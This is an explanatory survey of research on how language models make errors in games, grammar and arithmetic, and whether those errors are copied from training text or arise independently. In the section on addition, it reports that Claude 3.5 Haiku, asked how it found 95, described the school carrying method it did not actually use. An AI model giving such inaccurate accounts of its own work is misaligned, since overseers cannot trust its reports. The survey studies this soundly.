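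Their Othello results suggest how a model can predict accurately with a faulty picture of the world. After further training to reproduce the whole board, one type of model often got the colour of some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The model had first been trained to predict moves, and that task doesn't require it to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. The difference shows up in a new task that depends on the exact discs, such as working out which player has more.

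### Mistakes in word problems

The same approach works for reasoning in English. For *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates school-style word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a classroom. Each problem consists of shuffled sentences describing how the quantities depend on one another, followed by a question about the value of one of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, all calculations use only remainders after division by 23.

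Ye and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on arithmetic problems. Every training solution computes only the values the question requires, each after the values it depends on. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the solution computes X and then Y, but never E. The models solved 99% of new problems of similar difficulty. They also solved many that needed more steps than any in training, although accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest.

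The models made two types of mistake that never appeared in their training solutions. The first was to compute an unnecessary quantity, such as E in the example, which can still lead to the right answer. This almost never happened on ordinary test problems, but it happened up to about 0.4 times per correct solution when Ye and colleagues wrote a problem and then changed the question. The second was to start computing a quantity before the quantities it depends on were known, such as Y before X. This usually makes the solution wrong, because each step starts by naming the quantity to be computed, and the model cannot go back and delete the name.

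To trace these mistakes, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether each quantity was necessary and whether it was ready to compute. The classifiers were usually right, often more than 98% of the time. But when a model went on to compute an unnecessary quantity, the classifiers had labeled it necessary in roughly 50% to 83% of cases. The mistake was therefore often present before the model wrote the step, rather than introduced by random token sampling.

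The evidence for the second type is weaker. In about 40% to 60% of the cases where a model started on a quantity too early, its internal activity had wrongly marked the quantity as both necessary and ready. Ye and colleagues conclude that wrong answers come mainly from such internal errors, but these figures allow for other causes.

Students also calculate things they don't need and start on steps they cannot finish. Both mistakes are therefore probably convergent, though the models seem to make them through a different process. People usually work backwards from the question to find what they need. When the question came last, the models had worked out which quantities depended on which before they reached it, including dependencies irrelevant to the question.

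Ye and colleagues saw similar mistakes in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A companion paper with the same main title, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), reports that the most common reasoning mistake in this setting is starting to calculate a quantity too early. The small models cannot have learned this mistake from faulty examples, but GPT-4 might have, because the web contains many unfinished and incorrect solutions by students.

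### From small worlds to web-trained models

Because of that ambiguity, these experiments prove only that a kind of error can arise from correct data, not that the same error in a commercial model trained on web data arose that way.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) describes web-trained models that sometimes chose an illegal chess move even when given a list of the legal moves. Losing track of the pieces cannot fully explain this, because the models could have picked any move from the list. Web text also contains mistyped games and discussions of illegal moves, so the argument that Othello-GPT's errors were not copied from its training data does not apply here.

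Web-trained models also receive information that the small models lacked. Othello-GPT had to infer the rules from lists of moves, but the web contains rulebooks, explanations and corrected mistakes. Corrected mistakes and post-training feedback can both serve as negative examples, which Othello-GPT never had. A larger model might therefore avoid illegal moves for reasons that experiments on moves alone could not reveal.

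Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study included one test of web-trained models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Like the taxi models, it did well on the usual task but was incoherent on a closely related one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and nobody outside OpenAI can search its training data for the same inconsistency.

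The error rates transfer to other models even less well than the kinds of error do. Most of the models in these studies had around 100 million parameters, the largest had about 3 billion, and each learned a single narrow domain with a fixed format. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and Ye and colleagues decline to say that their findings apply directly to systems like GPT-4. Natural language has no complete set of rules that a program could use to check every sentence, so supporting a claim about what a web-trained model could have copied requires searching its training text.

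## Testing sentence grammar by searching and filtering the training text

The web text used to train a language model probably contains most of the mistakes that people make in writing. R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues checked for one type in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* They took 92 English verbs with an irregular past tense, added the regular ending to each, and searched for the results in the 7.7 billion words of web text used to train GPT-2. They found all 92 wrong forms, including "beginned" and "thinked".

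GPT-2 sometimes writes such forms too, as in "We builded a bath". Unlike the small networks, which learned only from correct verbs, GPT-2 could have copied "builded" from its training text. Testing with invented words does little more to rule out copying. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,339 three-letter nonsense words, all of which appeared in the training text because part of it lists every possible three-letter sequence. The plurals of 57% of them appeared there too.

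GPT-2 does more than copy, though. About 67% of its sentences had a grammatical structure not found in any training sentence, compared with 65% in a sample of human writing from similar web pages. The figure was 83% for Transformer-XL, which was trained on a much smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. McCoy and colleagues also examined GPT-2's coined words by hand and compared them with new words in the human sample.

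| | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| New words that are well formed | 96% | 99% |
| New words in a grammatically correct context | 94% | 97% |
| New acronyms that fit the full name | 28% | 81% |

When a coined plural noun needed a verb, GPT-2 chose the right form in 25 of 26 cases, even with three singular nouns between it and the verb. Its mistakes included "SQLes", "watchmakers's" and "the 752th year". "752th" uses the regular ending "-th" where English has the exception "-nd". Web pages almost certainly contain "22th", which makes the same mistake, so "752th" is unlikely to be a new kind of error.

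A better candidate comes from a passage about bullfighting. The prompt contained the Spanish word "torero", and GPT-2 continued with "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros". McCoy and colleagues think the model replaced "tore" with other forms of the verb "tear". The error would then be inflecting part of a noun that happens to be spelled like a verb, which people presumably do only as a joke. But all the examples come from one passage, in which GPT-2 later describes the bullfighters as a breed of dog, so there is little reason to think the error is systematic.

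### Looking for an error in the training text

If a developer has published a model's training text, anyone can search that text for an error the model makes. *Infini-gram*, a search tool for this purpose, handles a trillion tokens with a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All the places where "could of" occurs are therefore next to each other in the list. A program can find the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count.

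The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how *Infini-gram* (2024) turns such counts into a probability for the next word:

P(next word) = count(context followed by that word) ÷ count(context)

The context is the longest run of immediately preceding words that occurs in the collection. Suppose a sentence begins "Nobody told me she could", and the longest run found is "told me she could", which occurs 200 times, six of them before "of". The formula then gives "of" a probability of 6/200, or 3%. A model that also gives it 3% matches its data, but one that gives it 20% has either learned the pattern from somewhere else or exaggerated it.

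*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that highlights the longest runs of words in a model's answer that also occur in its training data, and shows the documents containing them within seconds. It searches the full training text of the open language model OLMo, several trillion tokens in all.

Both tools match only exact strings, however, so they cannot search directly for a kind of error. A search for "could of" also finds the correct "she could of course". A search for "key to the cabinets are" finds the correct "The lock and the key to the cabinets are missing" but misses the incorrect "The key to the drawers are missing". To search for a kind of error, an investigator has to describe it as a pattern of word classes, such as a singular noun, a preposition, a plural noun and a plural verb. Software can then label the words in the collection and pick out matches, but someone has to read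 them to see which are errors.

An exact search that finds nothing shows only that those words in that order are missing from the indexed text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* describes a similar problem with code. Renaming a program's variables breaks up the runs that OLMoTrace matches, and the 2026 study found the tool ineffective at identifying the true source for passages longer than 15 tokens. A pattern search is better, but it can still miss unusual wordings, and the index may leave out examples used in post-training.

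Even if a search finds examples of the error in the training text, the model might have made the same error without them. Finding out requires removing those examples and retraining the model.

### Removing a pattern and training again

Patil and colleagues (2024) used a method called filtered-corpus training to test 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they removed the sentences that directly illustrated it from a collection of Wikipedia text and trained models on the rest. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all the direct examples generally had only modest effects.

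In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied a rare English construction, such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun instead of the usual singular. They found 2,448 examples in a collection of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its utterances. They removed all of these and repeated other text so that every model was trained on the same amount.

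To pass the test, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than each of four faulty versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and one each without the article, the adjective and the number. The test adjusted the scores for the length of the phrase and how common its words were. A model that guessed would pass (½)⁴ of the time, or 6.25%.

| Training text | Accuracy on phrases like "a beautiful five days" |
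|---|---|
| Unaltered | about 70% |
| All detected examples removed | 47% |
| Examples replaced with "five beautiful a days" | about 43% |

The models therefore learned much of the construction without seeing it. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored 0%, even on the unaltered text. The models seem to have learned partly from related constructions, such as "a few days is all we need", where English also treats several days as a single quantity. When Misra and Mahowald removed sentences like this too, the unseen construction became 36.5% less likely on average.

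They also checked their filter on a final set of hand-labelled examples. It found 17 of 18, and the one it missed contained a typo. To test whether missed examples could explain the result, they assumed the filter had missed 300 and added 300 phrases with scrambled word order to the training text. Their conclusions did not change.

The scrambled phrases are the closest thing here to an experiment on errors. Models trained on phrases like "five beautiful a days" scored 37% on a matching test of that word order, less than the 43% they scored on the correct order, which they had never seen. What they learned from the rest of the English text evidently counteracted the scrambled examples.

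Apart from those phrases, these experiments removed correct constructions and tested whether models would still get them right. Testing an error means removing sentences that contain it and checking whether models still make it. If they do, they did not need direct examples of it.

But the remaining text can still encourage an error. "A number of people are waiting" is correct, but a learner could take it as evidence that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. Dai and colleagues show how much such indirect evidence can matter. After setting aside the direct examples of each grammatical point, they estimated which remaining sentences had most influenced a model's preferences. They removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

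For the five points of grammar with enough direct examples, Dai and colleagues also compared this with removing 60,000 direct examples. The indirect examples mattered more. They tended to share part of the grammatical structure in question, and similar vocabulary explained much less of their influence. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) likewise reports no consistent effect of removing direct examples, and notes that removing complex sentences may make the remaining text easier to learn from. Deleting only the sentences that contain an error may therefore leave its most influential sources in the training text.

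### Agreement errors in people and models

Linzen and Leonard came close to filtering out an error by dropping training examples in which the subject and verb disagreed. Their networks still made the mistake psychologists call agreement attraction, in which the verb agrees with a misleading noun (the attractor) instead of the subject. But they used an automatic parser to find the disagreements, and it could have missed some. If the parser labeled "cabinets" as the subject of "The key to the cabinets are lost", the sentence would have stayed in the training data.

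Linzen and Leonard also had 384 people choose between "is" and "are" after similar openings. Like the people, the networks made more errors when the subject was singular and the attractor was plural. This similarity looks convergent, though the parser may have missed some errors in the training text.

When the attractor was inside a relative clause, as in "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", people made slightly fewer errors than after "The demo tape from the popular rock singers", while the networks made many more. The networks also made more errors when there were two attractors, as in "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". For people, "worms" affected the error rate but "trees" made no significant difference.

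Linzen and Leonard traced the networks' errors to an assumption that relative clauses are short. In "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers…", the next verb should agree with "tigers", the noun right before it. As the clause got longer, the networks more often made the verb agree with "lion", as if the clause had already ended. This is a good candidate for a novel error because the assumption predicts where mistakes will occur, and the networks could have learned it from correct sentences, in which most relative clauses are presumably short. But Linzen and Leonard did not test people on these sentences.

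The result may also depend on the training task, since the networks learned only to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Arehalli and Linzen (2020), in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, trained similar networks to predict every word in 80 million words of Wikipedia. They then used the networks to simulate six experiments that psychologists had run on people.

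| What people do | What the networks did |
|---|---|
| Attractors have more effect in prepositional phrases than in relative clauses | The same |
| After "the boy or the girls", the verb tends to agree with the nearer noun | The same |
| Attractors make wrong verbs seem acceptable, but don't make right verbs seem wrong | The same |
| In "the threat to the presidents of the company", the middle noun has more effect than the last | The opposite |
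| "The gang on the motorcycles" gets more plural verbs than "the gang near the motorcycles" | No difference |
| "The waitress who sat near the girls" causes more attraction than "the waitress who sat the girls" | No difference |

The first row reverses the earlier finding about relative clauses. Arehalli and Linzen suggest that the change in training explains the reversal. Wikipedia's mistakes stayed in the training text this time, so the errors the networks share with people may come from that text. The fourth row is harder to explain that way, because if the networks had copied human attraction errors, the middle noun should have had more effect on them, as it did on people.

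Better models still make different errors from people. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024), GPT-2 made fewer agreement errors than the older networks, but its pattern of errors was no closer to that of humans. Training the older networks on news articles instead of Wikipedia also changed which errors they made. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023) reports that a matching noun helped people judge sentences, whereas a mismatching noun led T5, a Google language model, to accept ungrammatical ones.

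Von der Malsburg and Padó found that models closely matched human reading times for phrases like "the slogan on the posters", but they called their results for relative clauses "chaotic". One of their sentences was "The marine who the officers want to promote". In ten of eleven models, having "marine" instead of "marines" made the correct verb "want" easier to predict, the opposite of what theories of attraction predict. Models from the same family tended to give similar results, which Von der Malsburg and Padó think could come from copying attraction errors in the training text. They leave the analysis of that text to future work.

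### Asking for a judgement or comparing probabilities

Whether a model makes a grammatical error can depend on how researchers test it. Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences covering eight points of grammar were correct. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that the models did better than chance, but their accuracy was low. They often changed their answers to the same question and tended to say yes, unlike the people in the study.

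Hu, Mahowald and colleagues disputed the conclusion in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). They compared the probabilities that models gave to matched correct and incorrect sentences, instead of asking the models. By that measure, the models' preferences agreed well with human judgements. Leivada, Dentella and a colleague objected that this applies different standards to people and models, because the people had to answer a question.

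The two measures are useful for different questions. A model can answer "Is this sentence grammatical?" wrongly without a mistake in its grammar, because its answer also depends on how it interprets the word "grammatical" and puts its preference into words. Yes-or-no answers are also still unreliable in newer models. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) finds that they change with the form of the question, although its questions are about stories, not grammar.

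Comparing the probabilities of matched sentences is the better measure of what a model learned from its training text. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) explains that a fixed probability cut-off would not work, because there are infinitely many correct sentences and some must fall below it. The objection about unequal standards is easy to meet for agreement errors, because researchers can ask people to choose between "is" and "are", as Linzen and Leonard did, and compare the model's probabilities for the same two words.

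### A test for one error

These methods can be combined to find out where a model's agreement errors come from. Before training anything, the investigator should define the error by a narrow rule, such as "after a singular subject followed by a preposition and a plural noun, the verb is plural", and write the test sentences.

The next step is to remove the error from an open collection of around 100 million words. Software labels the words and picks out every sentence that fits the pattern, and people decide which of these contain the error. Starting with a loose pattern that catches too much is safer, as Misra and Mahowald did when they checked their filter.

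People then read 3,000 of the remaining sentences to estimate how many errors are left. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so if they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

The sample must come from sentences where the error could occur. Linzen (2019) notes that 95% of the subject–verb pairs in Wikipedia have no attractor between them, so only about 150 of 3,000 randomly chosen pairs would have one. Finding no errors in those 150 would show only that the error rate is below about 2%. If all 3,000 pairs had attractors, finding no errors would show that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. About 64,000 of the 1.27 million examples that Linzen and Leonard used would have an attractor, so even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 64 errors.

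The readers may also miss errors, because attraction makes wrong verbs look acceptable. They should mark the subject of each sentence before judging the verb. The investigator can add known errors to measure how many the readers miss.

The investigator then trains several models on each version of the text. Models in different groups should start from the same random weights and train on the same amount of text in the same order, as far as the changes allow. One group learns from the original text and another from the text with the errors removed. A control group learns from text with an equal number of correct sentences of the same structure removed. A fourth group learns from text with both the errors and the correct sentences that resemble them removed, such as "A number of people are waiting".

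All the models then choose between "is" and "are" in new sentences. The size of the attraction effect is the difference between the error rates after "the key to the cabinets" and "the key to the cabinet". With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Training text | Errors after "cabinet" | Errors after "cabinets" | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 14% | 12 points |
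| Some correct sentences removed | 2% | 14% | 12 points |
| Errors removed | 2% | 11% | 9 points |
| Errors and similar correct sentences removed | 2% | 7% | 5 points |

In this example, removing the errors reduces attraction by 3 points, so the model inherited that much from them. Another 4 points depend on correct sentences that resemble the error. The remaining 5 points come from something else, such as the way the model learns or evidence that neither filter removed.

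Training a further group of models on text with planted errors could help rule out leftover errors as the explanation. Suppose the investigator plants the error in 1% of the sentences where it could occur, and attraction rises by half a point. If the effect is roughly proportional, a leftover rate below 0.1% would add less than 0.05 points, far too little to explain the remaining 5 points.

People should take the same test. If they also show attraction, the part of the model's attraction that does not depend on errors in the training text is convergent. The investigator could look for a novel error by using the same design with the rule about long relative clauses, if people do not make that mistake.

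### Current models in smaller languages

Grammatical errors are easier to find in languages with less training text. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories in Urdu and labelled the errors by hand. They found that the models often made basic mistakes of grammar and meaning.

*Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) describes prompts that contain explicit grammar rules for Tulu, a language of southern India with very little text online. Human evaluators rated 78% to 85% of the output as grammatical and found contamination from other languages in 5% to 7%. When the prompts contained incorrect rules, performance fell by 47 percentage points. Some of a model's errors in a small language may therefore come from its instructions rather than its training text.

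*Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (2025) gives examples from an older model, Llama 3.1. The model sometimes left out Turkish case endings, which mark a noun's role in the sentence, and mixed Mandarin vocabulary into Cantonese. People who write Cantonese use Mandarin words too, so the model may have picked up the mixing from its training text. Learners of Turkish commonly leave out case endings, but adult native speakers presumably do so much less often, so whether this counts as a human error depends on which group the model is compared with.

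None of these studies traced the errors to training text, and the developers of the three models tested in Urdu have not published their training text. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests whether models can spot grammatical mistakes in many languages, draws on both native speakers' mistakes and known model mistakes. Its instructions suggest asking a chatbot for examples of either type in a single request. Labelling the two types separately would make the collection more useful for finding errors that people do not make.

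An advantage of studying a small language such as Tulu is that its speakers may be able to read much of the Tulu text in an open training collection, which nobody could do for English. They would also have to consider neighbouring languages, because a sentence pattern that is wrong in Tulu may be correct in Kannada, and the model may have learned it from Kannada text.

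## Tracing arithmetic mistakes inside the model

Searching the training text can show where a model might have learned an error, but researchers have to examine the model's computation to see how it produces the error. Arithmetic suits this work because a program can check every answer, and because psychologists worked out the causes of many human arithmetic mistakes decades ago.

### Children's faulty procedures

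Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, explained many of children's mistakes in arithmetic as the result of following a slightly wrong procedure. They compared such faults to bugs in computer programs. The most common bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. A pupil with this bug works out 253 − 118 as follows:

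- units: 8 − 3 = 5
- tens: 5 − 1 = 4
- hundreds: 2 − 1 = 1

The pupil writes 145 instead of 135. The same bug would also produce 105 for 133 − 38, where the right answer is 95. It would produce a correct answer for 258 − 113, where no column needs borrowing. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accepted a bug as real only if it generated the answers to an entire test.

*Arithmetic Procedures are Induced From Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) lists 78 subtraction bugs and how many of 1,147 pupils had each one. Of these pupils, 103 had only the smaller-from-larger bug, and another 12 had it along with others.

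VanLehn argues that children get many of these bugs from correct examples, which would mean that they too can make kinds of errors their examples do not contain. Lessons on borrowing start with two-column problems such as 65 − 19, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. A pupil who learns to borrow from the leftmost column will get every such problem right, but will answer 166 instead of 256 to 365 − 109. Six pupils in the sample had this bug. Generalising from examples accounts for between 33% and 85% of the observed bugs, depending on how strict the test is.

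The same research offers unusually good evidence of errors that people do *not* make. A pupil who took the words "borrow from the tens column" literally would borrow from that column in longer problems too, even when the hundreds column needed the extra ten. VanLehn reports that nobody has ever observed this, and that the project's diagnosticians and teachers never expect to. However, the catalogue of bugs is not a complete record of children's errors. Orey and Burton note in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) that diagnostic programs of this type could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

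### How to trace a computation

A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and layers of small units called neurons, which process the information at each token. Researchers find out which components matter for a sum by swapping the components' activity between two problems, a technique called activation patching.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used "226 − 68 =" as their main example. They recorded a model's internal activity on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", then ran the model on the subtraction with one component's activity replaced by the recorded activity. If this lowers the probability of the correct answer, 158, that component helped to produce it. Researchers can also set neurons' activity to zero. Both methods test whether part of the model affects the answer, whereas a probe only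 shows that some information is present. The model may not use that information, as was often the case with Balogh and Jelasity's chess models.

Researchers have traced addition in models from 2021 to 2024, which had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Current leading models can reason in writing or run code, and they now add numbers of this size reliably.

### Addition from partial answers

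In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic. They could match 91% of the most important neurons to simple heuristics. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. When the answer to a subtraction is 158, each of these neurons slightly raises the scores of several possible answers rather than computing 158 itself, and 158 scores highest because it gets the most combined support.

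Silencing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the failed problems, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. Those heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on the problems the model got right. The difference was small, but the model seems to fail when its partial rules together give the correct answer too little support, not because it follows one wrong rule, as a child with a bug in their procedure does.

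Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent each number by its position on a line, which gives its rough size, and on four circles. The circles work like clock dials that repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The 10-step dial gives the last digit, and the 2-step dial shows whether the number is odd or even. To add 36 and 59, the model in effect turns the 10-step dial by 6 and then by 9, which leaves it at 5.

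Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's real activity with positions calculated from this description, and the model kept most of its ability to add. They could not isolate the step in which the model turns the dials. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model doing similar parallel sums on dials of 2, 5 and 10 steps when it works out a month.

The two accounts are compatible. For example, a neuron that responds only to odd sums is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and its response also depends on the 2-step dial.

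### One sum, two paths

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a replacement for part of the model, built from "features" that are easier to interpret than neurons, and then mapped how the features influenced one another. They checked the map by suppressing features in the original model.

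The model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised table, in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to the numbers from 90 to 99, the answer must be 95, the only one that ends in 5.

The paths can fail separately, and the wrong answers differ from some of those that the school method would give.

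| Method | What goes wrong | Answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Two paths | The last-digit path gives 8 instead of 5 | 98 |
| Two paths | The size path is ten too low | 85 |
| Two paths | The size path is ten too high | 105 |
| School method | The pupil forgets to carry the 1 | 85 |
| School method | The pupil writes both column totals in full | 815 |

Experiments support the first row. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the date of a journal citation, because the year can be calculated from the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In the sum itself, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed it to 91, which this simple account does not predict.

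When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's explanations, but learned to add in a different way. A model's account of a mistake is therefore poor evidence of how the mistake arose. The tracing method also has limits, and Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

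### Sums that miss by ten

A large set of mistakes can show which method a model used, but a single answer of 85 can't, because either method could produce it. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It got 19.5% of them wrong. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high.

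Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's low answers were not significantly concentrated in sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, as they should be if the model had simply failed to carry. GPT-J apparently misses by ten about as readily in sums like 32 + 41, where there is nothing to carry, as in sums like 36 + 59.

The dials suggest another explanation. Those with 2, 5 and 10 steps all return to the same position after ten steps, so they read the same for 85, 95 and 105. Only the 100-step dial and the line separate these numbers, and on the dial neighbouring answers are just a tenth of a turn apart. GPT-J's final scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. Smaller numbers also tend to score higher, which would explain why more answers were too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test this explanation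 by intervening in the model, so their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence against forgotten carries.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers in addition were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. When the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong 3% of the time if the tens differed, 6% if the units differed and 8% if the hundreds differed. People would presumably find it easiest when the hundreds differed.

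If we classify GPT-J's errors only as answers that are off by exactly ten, they are a kind that people also make when they forget to carry. It is more accurate to say that GPT-J is off by ten whether or not there is anything to carry, and errors of that kind may be new. Someone would have to give people the same sums to confirm this.

### Why the middle digits of a product go wrong

Multiplication is harder because most digits of the answer depend on many digits of the question. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on for the first factor and b₀, b₁ and so on for the second. The digit cₖ of the product then comes from a running total:

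total(k) = (the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry(k − 1)

The digit cₖ is the last digit of this total, and the rest of the total is the next carry. In 1234 × 5678, the units digit needs only one small product, 4 × 8 = 32, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 3. The fourth digit from the right needs four products, 4 × 5 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 8 = 60, plus a carry of 6 that depends on six earlier products. The total is 66, so the digit is 6.

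In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on pairs of four-digit numbers and their products. It got fewer than 1% of new problems completely right. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit of the product, and eventually the third-lowest, but never learned the four in between.

A model of the same size reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues first included written working in the training examples, then gradually removed it until the model had to produce the answer directly. This model's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier tokens, and its second layer collects the ones needed for the answer. In the failed model, changing an early digit of the question did not affect the middle digits of the answer as it should have.

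To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues trained another model without any written working, but also trained it to predict the running total. This model learned to multiply perfectly. So the original architecture could represent the solution, but ordinary training failed to find it.

A larger 12-layer network did no better than the original, although Bai and colleagues also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. When the digits are laid out in a grid, much as school pupils do on paper, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. In both accounts, the errors come from a poor match between the task and the learner, as with the trigram model that confuses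 "his" and "her".

A different explanation for errors also becomes plausible when models write out their working. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) studies newer models, including DeepSeek R1 and versions of Gemini, on long, repetitive tasks. It proposes that attention becomes imprecise when a problem contains many similar tokens, and derives a formula for the error rate. The formula fits several tasks well. In some of them the prompt spelled out the algorithm, so the errors cannot all come from not knowing the method. However, the evidence for this explanation is only the formula's fit, since the study did not include interventions inside the models.

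### Computed errors can still be inherited

Tracing can show that a model computed a wrong answer instead of recalling it. GPT-J could produce "32 + 41 = 63" without having been trained on it, since a mechanism that works for most sums can also produce that answer. But a model can also compute an *inherited* error. If it had learned subtraction from the homework of pupils with the smaller-from-larger bug, tracing might reveal components that compare two digits and subtract the smaller from the larger. The model would apply the bug to numbers absent from its training data, just as Krestnikov's models applied a false rule learned from theirs.

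Bai and colleagues trained their models only on correct products, so the models cannot have copied their wrong middle digits from the data. The missing computation explains why the errors fall in the middle digits. GPT-J learned from web text, which must contain some wrong sums. Those seem unlikely to have taught it to be off by ten whether or not the sum involves a carry, but nobody has searched for them.

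Most tracing starts from correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, ran their patching experiments only on problems that the models solved. They compared wrong answers with right ones afterwards, but did not trace a wrong answer through the model from beginning to end.

### Counting letters and comparing decimals

Two other failures became famous in 2024, and both are usually attributed to models reading tokens instead of single characters. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most models of the time answered that "strawberry" contains two *r*s. It explains that a model receives a number for each token rather than the letters. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered correctly if the user first asked them to list the letters and then to count. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, was right without this help but took about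 22 seconds.

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) finds that models could recognise the letters in a word but not count them. Tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a model that knew nothing about spelling could not have recognised the letters. The frequency of the word and its tokens made no significant difference. The number of letters that occurred more than once was most strongly linked to errors, and most models failed on words in which a letter appeared more than twice. This suggests a problem with counting as well as spelling.

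*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested models on 500 randomly chosen words, and all of them had trouble counting characters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) tests the token explanation more directly by formatting strings in four ways, which changes the tokens but keeps the letters the same. It concludes that tokens can cause a wrong answer even if a model counts perfectly, because the model may lack information about how many *r*s a given token contains. GPT-4 still made such mistakes when it reasoned step by step. Written steps probably help most when they split the word into single letters.

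The other failure was the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes this one to tokens. 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model then compares 11 with 9. But *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) treats the mistake as dependent on prompt format, and tests this by intervening inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its two main prompts ask whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, once with "Q:" in front and once without. Adding "Q:" should not change how the numbers split into tokens, so if it changes the answer, the split is not the only cause.

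Step-by-step reasoning did not always correct this mistake. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, compared 9.11 with 9.8 in writing. It noted that the whole-number parts were equal, then wrongly concluded that 9.11 was larger because 11 is greater than 8.

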